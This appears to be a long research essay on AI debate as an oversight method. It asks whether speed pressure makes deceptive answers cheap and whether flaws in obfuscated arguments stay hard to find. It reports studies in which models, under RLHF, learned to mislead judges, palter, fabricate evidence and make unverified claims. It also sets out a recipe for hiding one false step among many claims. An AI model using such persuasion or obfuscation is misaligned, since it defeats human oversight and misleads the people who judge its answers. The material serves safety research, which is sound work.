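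Most judges will be well informed about some questions and not others. A model could learn to tell which claims a judge will check, look up the truth for those, and say whatever sounds right for the rest. A judge who checks passport times but never postal delays would get accurate passport times and reassuring guesses about the post. Looking up the truth takes more computation than guessing, so a speed penalty would reward the model for looking it up only for claims the judge checks.

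## The argument that fast answers tend to be plausible evasions

A model that looks up only what its judge checks has found a shortcut. Such shortcuts may come naturally to any system that answers quickly, and this is the basis of the case that amortization mostly helps dishonest play:

1. A fast habit often answers an easier question than the one asked.
2. The easier question is often "What would sound right?"
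3. Judges reward answers that sound right.
4. So training makes plausible evasions cheap sooner than it makes honest answers cheap.

In the passport example, a reassuring remark doesn't depend on the processing time or the trip date, so a model can learn one such remark and give it to every traveller.

A fast answer could be an evasion, such as "Times vary, but most people are fine", or a confident guess, such as "Yes, it takes two weeks" from a model with no basis for that figure. The guess can be checked, but it is still dishonest because it hides the model's uncertainty. Much of the evidence for the argument concerns confident claims rather than strict evasions.

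### Answering an easier question

Psychologists call this kind of switch attribute substitution, a term from *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. Someone asked to judge one thing, such as how likely an event is, instead judges something that comes to mind more easily, such as how typical it seems, and often doesn't notice. In one of their examples, students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first but closely correlated when the dating question did, apparently because the students then judged their happiness by their love lives.

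Kahneman and Frederick listed three conditions under which people substitute an easier judgment for a harder one. The thing they have to judge is hard to assess, something related comes to mind easily, and slower, more critical thinking fails to reject the substitution. A penalty for slow answers could make that last failure more common in a language model by discouraging the reasoning that might have caught the mistake. This is only an analogy with people, but models do make errors that fit it.

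In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, which DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, found by spelling out the word. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The model had evidently learned that such a question is answered with a date, but not which date was correct.

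Kalai and colleagues trace this to the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not memorized. According to their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Plausible wrong answers are therefore easy for the model to produce before any judge has rewarded one.

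A quick wrong answer can lead a model to make further false claims in its defence. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then explained it with at least one false claim. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of these mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so the models could recognise most of the false claims but still made them after committing to an answer. Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to avoid this, which it loses if it has learned to skip the reasoning.

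### What hurried judges reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in two tasks that judges approved of a model's answers more often after RLHF, even though the answers were no more likely to be right. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model based on people's ratings or an automatic imitation of them.

In the reading task, a small language model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

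The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They did not have enough human ratings to do the same for programming. But they noticed that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students' verdicts matched each other.

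| Task | Source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | General user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. People had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

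Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through an argument. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument cited made-up economic statistics that persuaded the reviewer. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every one of the three to five tests a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

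These results support the premise that judges with little time reward what sounds right. They also weaken the idea that consistency favours truth, since training made the false arguments more consistent. However, the models committed to wrong answers and defended them better, which is not evasion. The researchers did not measure how much computation the answers took, so the experiment shows that persuasion improved before accuracy did, but not that persuasion required less computation.

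### Claims that no longer depend on what the model knows

Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers with the truth, but not with the models' beliefs. A year later, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with beliefs, and could therefore distinguish indifference to truth from honest mistakes.

They used a simulated shop in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the prices. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in a third it showed that the product did not, and in a third it did not mention the feature. They compared the language model Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant made each kind of claim, before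 → after that training.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was uncertain | Claimed the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when the product lacked it. Training cut this difference to 30 points, so the assistant's answers still depended on its information, but far less than before.

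To see whether the model had become confused about the products, the researchers also estimated its beliefs. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index is 0 for a model whose claims always follow its beliefs and 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to them. A model that consistently stated the opposite of its beliefs would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on them. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had lost track of it.

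This is strong evidence that rewarding approval can produce indifference to truth. The evidence that it produces evasion is weaker. The researchers counted four kinds of misleading language in the shop:

| Kind | Example | Increase after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering, or misleading with true statements | Mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks | 57.8% |
| Unverified claims | Promising faster delivery without evidence | 55.6% |
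| Empty rhetoric | Praising a car's "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8% |
| Weasel words | "Studies suggest our product may help" | 26.8% |

Weasel words are the closest of these to evasion, and they increased the least. They also no longer had a measurable effect on how well customers chose, while the harm from paltering nearly doubled. An AI model assigned these labels, and people who labelled the same kinds of answers often disagreed with each other, so the counts are less certain than the figures for claims about the feature.

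Vague language was much more common in politics, where GPT-4o-mini used weasel words in 83% of its answers to one set of questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 36%. A shop assistant can please nearly every customer by promising the feature, but almost any definite political opinion will displease someone. Evasion may therefore be most rewarding when the model can't tell which answer the judge wants.

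### Whether slower answers are more honest

If fast habits favoured dishonesty in general, models should be less honest when they answer immediately than when they reason first. *Think Before You Lie* tests this directly by having models recommend either the honest or the deceptive option in dilemmas where being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

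The researchers measured the fast answer as the probability the model gave to each option immediately after reading the dilemma. For the slow answer, the model first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Reasoning made the honest option more likely across several families of open models, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash, a model trained to reason, more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

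The fast answers were mostly honest, though. When the models had to answer at once, they gave the honest option the higher probability about 80% of the time. This preference weakened when being honest meant giving up more.

The deceptive answers were also less stable. Rewording the dilemma, letting the model answer again or adding random noise to its internal activity changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. In another test, the researchers took the internal states that preceded two recommendations of the same kind and gradually blended one into the other. In the model Gemma-3-12B, the deceptive recommendation lost its majority at some point during the blending in 31 of 192 pairs, while the honest recommendation never did.

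This instability may explain why reasoning helped. When another AI model read the reasoning with the conclusion removed, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, about as well as guessing. If the reasoning had made a case for each recommendation, both kinds should have been easy to predict. The researchers instead suggest that writing more text moves the model through many internal states, and that the model tends to end up in an honest state because honest states cover a larger region. If so, honest answers did not need the extra computation as a hard calculation does, but a speed penalty could still make the model less honest by giving it less time to leave a deceptive state.

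These dilemmas differ from debate because the prompt spelled out the honest option, so the model never had to find out what was true, and there was no vague third option to choose. All the models had also been trained to be good assistants, and the researchers leave open whether this made deception unstable. If so, the fast honest answers are an example of training turning honesty into a habit that takes little computation.

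Reasoning had mixed effects when models gave advice instead of choosing between two options. Liang and colleagues told models to reason before advising users on products and services. GPT-4o-mini then used empty rhetoric in 20.9% more of its answers and paltering in 11.5% more, and other models changed in the same direction. Most models used fewer weasel words. Reasoning seems to have made their advice more definite but no less misleading, perhaps because choosing which true facts to mention benefits from thought. Morales and colleagues found that models told to disregard the truth used more reasoning tokens than models told to be truthful, so fast answers aren't always the dishonest ones.

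### "I don't know" is just as cheap

A model that lacks the answer can admit this in as few tokens as any evasion. If evasion were attractive only because it takes little computation, honest admissions of ignorance would be just as attractive. In the simulated shop, though, training made the assistant far less likely to admit uncertainty when it lacked the information. Admitting it took no more computation than before, but customers preferred to hear that the product had what they wanted.

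Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary tests of language models create the same incentive. Most award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

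Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty is

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

This is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper lists 2, which does not fit its own formula) and 9 points for 90%. For a model with probability p of being right, the average score of an answer is

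p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for guessing is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

The effect of a speed penalty also depends on how answers are scored. Suppose that each token lowers the score by 0.001 points, and that a model asked when a passport will arrive can work out the date, guess, or admit that it doesn't know. The figures below are invented.

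| Strategy | Tokens | Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty for errors | Average score, 1 point off for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out slowly | 1,000 | 95% | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Guess | 10 | 30% | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| Say "I don't know" | 10 | – | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Work it out by habit, after training | 100 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Before the model has learned to work out the answer quickly, the speed penalty makes guessing the best strategy if wrong answers aren't penalized, and saying "I don't know" the best if they lose a point. The fast answer is dishonest in the first case and honest in the second, although both use the same number of tokens.

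Once the model can work out the answer in 100 tokens, doing so is best under both kinds of scoring, even if it loses some accuracy. This fast method would still beat guessing if it were right more than 39% of the time, and with a penalty for errors it would beat "I don't know" if it were right more than about 55% of the time. Amortization can therefore remove the advantage of guessing, but only if training reaches that point. A model that already gets 0.29 points from guessing may rarely try the slow method, which at first scores lower, and so may never practise it enough to make it fast. This is the most convincing reason to expect fast guesses to develop before fast honest answers.

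Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These are its figures from October and November 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
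| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Even with the most reasoning its settings allow, GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed on more than half of these questions, so guessing is not just a result of haste. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than any other model it tested, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The firm has since revised the test, so figures from different dates are only roughly comparable. Still, the range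 from 4% to 59% among models tested within weeks of each other suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and is not an unavoidable result of learning to answer quickly.

But a model that says "I don't know" about everything, including things it knows, is evading. To admit ignorance honestly, it has to judge whether it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity contains information about how likely its answer is to be right, so this judgment may not take much computation.

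Admitting ignorance is also harder to reward in a debate than in a test. A test can give every model that declines to answer the same score, but a debate has one winner, and a judge who wants an answer will tend to pick the debater who offers one. The honest debater therefore has to show that its ignorance is justified, which may take many more tokens than admitting it.

### What a better-informed judge would reward

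Like the judge who checks passport times, a customer who could check whether each phone supported 5G would not reward a false promise, however easy it was to make.

Wen and colleagues tested something close to this by training models with a reward for correct answers instead of one that imitated human approval. The models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the original models became persuasive because their reward did little to encourage accuracy, not because they were unable to improve.

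The comparison used tasks with known answers, which a judge lacks on the questions debate is meant for. Giving the judge more time or better tools would help only partly. The students could already run the programs and write their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs passed those tests. A judge could also learn to recognize new persuasive habits if developers trained it alongside the model, though the model could develop others as it kept learning.

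Judges could also wait for the outcome. A customer who rates the assistant on the spot rewards a pleasant promise, while one who rates it after using the phone for a week knows whether the phone supports 5G. Liang and colleagues took their shop scenarios from their earlier work, which used simulated hindsight in this way. The method works best for questions whose answers soon become obvious, such as when a passport will arrive, which excludes many questions about policy or science.

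### Debate rules that force precise claims

In a debate, the opponent can challenge an evasive answer. If Bob tells the traveller that "most people who apply promptly are fine", Alice can ask whether this passport will arrive within three weeks. Under Barnes and colleagues' rule that debaters cannot rely on claims they refuse to endorse, Bob can then answer yes and risk a contradiction, answer no and lose the argument, or refuse and give up the point.

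Such a rule makes evasion harder because it turns one vague sentence into a series of commitments. The stock phrase still takes few tokens, but it no longer settles anything. Bob now needs a specific false claim that fits whatever the judge already knows, so the effort of evading is much closer to that of lying.

The rule has to leave room for honest uncertainty, however. If debaters could answer only yes or no, an honest debater who was unsure would have to guess, just as models do on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Allowing them to state a probability avoids this. When someone later finds out what happened, the judge can score the probability q that a debater stated with a standard rule:

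score = 1 − (outcome − q)²

The outcome is 1 if the passport arrived in time and 0 if it did not. Suppose Bob's information gives it a 5% chance of having arrived in time. His average score is about 0.95 if he says 5%, 0.75 if he hedges by saying 50%, and about 0.14 if he confidently says 95%. A debater does best by stating the probability that its information supports, and a vague answer loses points even though it can never be completely wrong.

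If nobody will find out what happened, the judge cannot use this score and has to rely on the opponent to challenge the claim, which takes effort from the honest side too. Bob can produce another vague sentence in a few tokens, while Alice has to notice what it leaves out and write a question that makes him state it. Requiring opening claims to include a date, a quantity or a probability would save her some of this work, because Bob would have to be specific before she asked.

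Precise claims can still mislead. "Expedited service took two weeks last year" is specific and true, but a traveller who hears it will probably draw the wrong conclusion. This is paltering, which grew the most in the simulated shop and did the most harm there after training. Alice can expose it with one question about this year's processing time, but only if she knows or suspects the time has changed.

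## Why finding the flaw in a false argument may stay expensive

Alice can expose a misleading claim about passports with one question because she knows which claim to challenge. In a longer argument, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Training could make a model very fast at answering while barely speeding up its search for the wrong step.

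### How to build an argument whose flaw is hard to find

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for obfuscated arguments that works for almost any answer, true or false. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and support the answer if people accept it. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, supporting each of these in the same way.

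A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw. Suppose the answer, F, is false, and the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. The argument then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 is false. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 counts as true, since logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Someone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim to challenge.

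The debater can split both claims again with new statements that have a 50% chance of being true, and exactly one of the resulting four claims will be false. After k rounds of splitting, only one of the 2^k claims is false. Twenty rounds give 1,048,576 claims, and someone who checked 1,000 of them at random would find the false one about 0.1% of the time. If the debate follows a single claim from each round to the next, the dishonest debater only has to make twenty splits and never has to write out all the claims.

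As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to look at every claim.

A judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments about the same kind of problem, and had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. In one of these arguments, the debaters' probabilities for the most basic claims never differed by more than about 4 percentage points. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on those claims, which is probably too much to expect. Checking individual steps also does little to help the judge, since almost every step of an obfuscated argument is right, as every step of an honest one is.

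### Why a fast answer doesn't reveal the flaw

Learned heuristics can make this problem worse. An expert can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to prove them to a layperson in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano explain that this confidence often comes from experience with similar problems, which the expert can't easily turn into steps others can check. A model's heuristics may work the same way, and a dishonest debater can choose supporting claims that those heuristics don't cover.

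Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly using patterns across millions of others, but have no argument for its translation short enough to give a judge.

Amortization could therefore widen the gap between what a model knows and what it can defend, even if it never makes lying any easier.

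### Whether RSA-2048 has prime factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. RSA encryption relies on such primes being hard to recover. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For 77, the remainder is 9, which proves that 77 isn't prime without identifying its factors, 7 and 11. Practical tests refine this idea, and for a number as large as RSA-2048 they need only a few thousand multiplications. The honest debater would give the result of the test and a proof that the test works.

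The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor of X or above, other than possibly itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but finding out which would take much more work. If it could always tell whether claim 1 was false, it could halve the range that contains the smaller factor with each new value of X. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so it could find that factor after about 1,024 answers. Reliably locating the flaw is therefore as hard as factoring the number, which no published method can do on existing computers in a practical amount of time.

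The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's defence by insisting that the proof of the test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error but can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that the test's proof is easy to check while factoring is hard, so failing to find an error in the proof is much stronger evidence that it is correct than failing to find one in the dishonest argument. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that split a range of numbers in this way. They were more worried about physics, where honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike. Even mathematicians have sometimes believed false proofs for years.

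### How much preparation can help a search

A model can learn to spot familiar mistakes quickly, but obfuscated arguments lack most of the conditions that favour this kind of learning. The flaw is in a different place each time, and a model that searches half the claims without finding it may have learned nothing about where it is.

The dishonest debater can also adapt. Suppose training teaches a model to judge a certain kind of supporting claim at a glance. The model no longer gives such claims a 50% chance of being true, so they no longer hide the flaw. But a dishonest copy of the same model can also identify these claims and switch to ones it still finds uncertain. Obfuscation stops working only if the model runs out of suitable uncertain claims.

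Cryptography gives a way to estimate how much work preparation can save in the hardest cases. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that no efficient method can take the output for a random input and find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, since reversing it means factoring the product. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, although nobody has proved that any exist.

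In 1980, the cryptographer Martin Hellman described how to prepare for reversing a function many times. Before any search, a computer applies the function repeatedly to produce long chains of values, and stores only the start and end of each chain. To reverse an output, it continues from that output until it reaches a stored end, then goes back to the start of that chain and recomputes it until it finds the value just before the output. This usually succeeds, but not always. Ignoring constant factors, the trade-off is

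TM² = N²

Here N is the number of possible inputs, M is the number of stored entries and T is the number of steps per search. Preparation takes about N steps. The table shows the trade-off for N = 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion inputs.

| Stored entries | Steps per search after preparation |
|---|---|
| 2^26.7 (about 107 million) | 2^26.7 (about 107 million) |
| 2^30 (about 1.1 billion) | 2^20 (about 1 million) |
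| 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) | 1 |

Without preparation, trying inputs one at a time would take about 550 billion steps on average. With 107 million stored entries, each search is about 5,000 times faster, and the time saved makes up for the preparation after about two or three searches. But computing the function forwards still takes only one step, so reversing it takes about 107 million times as many. Storing every answer would remove this gap but require about 10,000 times as much memory. With 2^256 possible inputs, even the preparation would be impossible, and a search using equal amounts of time and memory would still need about 2^171 of each.

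The comparison with debate is an analogy, not a published result. Training corresponds to the preparation, and a model's weights to the stored entries. If finding a flaw is like reversing a one-way function, training could reduce the computation needed to find it by a factor of thousands, and finding it could still take far more computation than hiding it. Hellman's method is only one way to prepare, so these figures don't rule out a better one.

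Flaws in most ordinary arguments are probably easier to find than the answers to cryptographic problems. Cryptographers choose functions that leave no clues to the input, while a bad argument about economics or medicine often contains familiar mistakes. A debater can also make partial progress. One of the researchers suggests in the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that mild obfuscation is common in tasks such as finding the best of many options, because someone who stops early can't rule out a better one. An opponent with more computing time can usually win those debates by finding a better option. Factoring is unusual in that a long search may produce nothing useful until it finds the answer.

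Barnes also thinks it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. But the physics arguments came from people debating ordinary physics problems, with no cryptography involved. So it is still unclear how often flaws are this hard to find.

The easy direction of a one-way function can also help the honest debater. Suppose a dishonest debater claims to know which range contains a number's prime factors. The honest debater can multiply two new primes and ask a copy of its opponent the same question about the product. The copy hasn't seen the debate, and the honest debater knows the right answer because it chose the primes. Catching a false claim this way takes only a few calculations.

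This method, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls a trapdoor, has gaps. The copy could answer "I don't know", and the researchers had no precise rule for when that should count against the original argument. For some problems, it also takes a lot of computation to make an example with a known answer. Take a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. If the task is to find an input with a given hash, the honest debater can make an example by choosing an input and computing its hash. But if the task is to find an input whose hash starts with a long row of zeros, making a solved example is as hard as solving the problem.

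### Writing out the whole argument

Changing the rules of debate can make it easier for the honest side to find the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a single step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can work through the same steps and compare the results line by line to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem in this step-by-step form would take.

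Finding the flaw may stay hard because people must be able to check each step. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation then has a million steps. If training makes the model's own solution ten times shorter, the explanation may still have a million steps, because people don't have the model's heuristics.

A recursive debate may avoid this if the honest debater knows which step to dispute. One debater writes the 1,000 short steps, the other picks one to dispute, and only that step gets the 1,000-step explanation. The total is 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the debater who writes the short version can include steps that neither side knows how to evaluate, and get just one of them wrong. The honest debater then doesn't know which step to dispute, and may have to expand all 1,000.

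### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive but gives the honest side an easier task. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to each claim and to the various combinations of claims. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can settle.

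Suppose a false argument has ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% probability and still give the whole argument 0%, since it is certain that one of the ten is wrong. The prover earns the difference between the estimate and the truth if it names the right direction, and loses that amount if it names the wrong one. If it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time out of ten:

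0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also earns nothing on average by saying "too high". The estimator avoids losing points without finding the flaw, because the prover can't show where the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can always do this, on average over many questions, with computation loosely comparable to the prover's. Their worst-case limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims the prover makes at each step. That factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The estimator in the example above needs almost no computation, but the general guarantee is practical only if the prover makes just a few claims at each step.

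The proof also doesn't give developers a practical way to produce such an estimator. Its procedure starts with equal probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers, which could take an exponential amount of computation to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models on this game, and they fell into degenerate strategies instead.

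Still, a learned heuristic is much better suited to estimating probabilities than to finding a hidden flaw. The estimator answers the same kind of question about every claim, gets feedback in each round, and loses only a few points for a small error. Experienced programmers can similarly tell that a long, tangled function probably contains bugs before they know where any of them are. If training improves this kind of judgment, amortization could greatly reduce the computation the estimator needs to play honestly. This is an inference from the structure of the game, and the theorem doesn't cover habits learned in training.

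The estimator also needs roughly the same knowledge as the prover. Irving explains in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that the debaters should have the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of one model. If the prover has heuristics that the estimator lacks, the prover may be able to identify which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong and exploit them.

### Stable arguments and what is lost without them

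An honest prover has a harder job under these rules than in ordinary debate. Since the estimator can doubt every claim a little, the prover needs an argument that survives a little doubt about each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. Suppose each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors combine,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

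A lower ρ means a more stable argument. The paper's first version defined stability using the conditional probability of a claim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the theorem by considering the probability of each claim separately.

Li and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that is true if most research papers on a subject support it. The table compares two versions of that argument with a proof in which every step must hold. For each, it shows how many supporting claims must be false for the conclusion to be false, and how likely a check of one randomly chosen supporting claim is to find a false one.

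| Argument | False claims needed | Chance of finding one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof must hold | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

A liar would find it much harder to hide 17 false claims than one. Obfuscated arguments rely on a single false claim among many, so they are unstable, meaning that one wrong claim can change the conclusion. But many true arguments are also unstable, including most mathematical proofs.

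An honest prover without a stable argument loses even if its answer is right and it can correctly answer every question about its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. A prover still gains nothing by lying, but the debate can no longer confirm the truth. Barnes points out that the method therefore doesn't solve the examples that motivated it. In the RSA debate, the honest side's proof that the test works would fail the stability requirement because every step matters.

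Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling such cases separately. Debaters could submit mathematical claims as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For software, the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that the code probably works even if a few tests are unconvincing.

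It is less clear how often stable arguments exist for other questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving stated in their 2025 summary that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but the corrected paper doesn't include that result. Even if the result held, someone would have to judge whether the evidence was independent, since ten news reports, for example, might all repeat one press release.

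Barnes suggests that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Looking for a second and third reason to believe something is a general habit that a model could practise in many debates. So training might also help the honest prover, as long as such evidence exists.

### Cheaper checking in the 2026 protocols

Two of the theory papers from 2026 reduce the work of checking without making flaws any easier to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with s elementary operations, it is at most

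log₂(s) + 3

For about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits. One debater writes out the result of every operation, the other points to an error, and the judge reads only the location of the error and the few values needed to check it. This reduces only the judge's work. The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and one of them still writes out a million results.

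*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent. A single model proves to a much weaker verifier that it did a calculation correctly, even when the calculation relies on human judgments. No honest critic has to find a flaw, so the difficulty of finding one no longer matters. The method works if the calculation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. If the calculation can tolerate errors in 1% of them, one version of the method needs to check only hundreds of judgments, however many the calculation used. But the method has nearly the same limit as prover-estimator debate. If a single wrong judgment can change the result, the verifier may have to check them all. The paper offers another method for that case, but it requires the answers to follow a strict algebraic pattern, which human judgments probably don't.

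The protocol by Li and colleagues changes the honest critic's task the most. The prover states an answer to each of its claims, and the critic first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise the critic picks a claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim. The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need any idea of which claims are false.

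If the prover is lying, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim in each round. Over d rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least

1 / ρ^d

With three rounds and the 66 supporting papers from the table, this probability is about 1 in 59. With 50 supporting papers it is 1 in 125,000, and with a 99-step proof it is about 1 in 970,000. Repeating the debate enough times makes the critic almost certain to catch the lie, but each repetition adds work for the honest side. That work is manageable when the argument is stable, but repeating the debate over an unstable argument is little better than checking everything.

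This critic's strategy should also be easier to learn than the estimator's. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best probabilities depend on what its particular opponent can detect, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. Li and colleagues' critic can use one strategy against every opponent and on every subject. Training can't speed this critic up much, because choosing a claim already takes little computation. Most of the remaining computation goes to repetitions, and a faster critic would need just as many.

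Li and colleagues proved that the minimum number of judgments for any rules that treat human judgment as a black box is also proportional to ρ^d. Their proof assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another, so it doesn't rule out help from learned heuristics. Real judgments follow patterns, and a model that has learned those patterns could guess where a false claim is likely to be. It would lose this advantage against an opponent that knows the same patterns and hides the flaw where they don't help.

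## Experiments that train honest and dishonest models side by side

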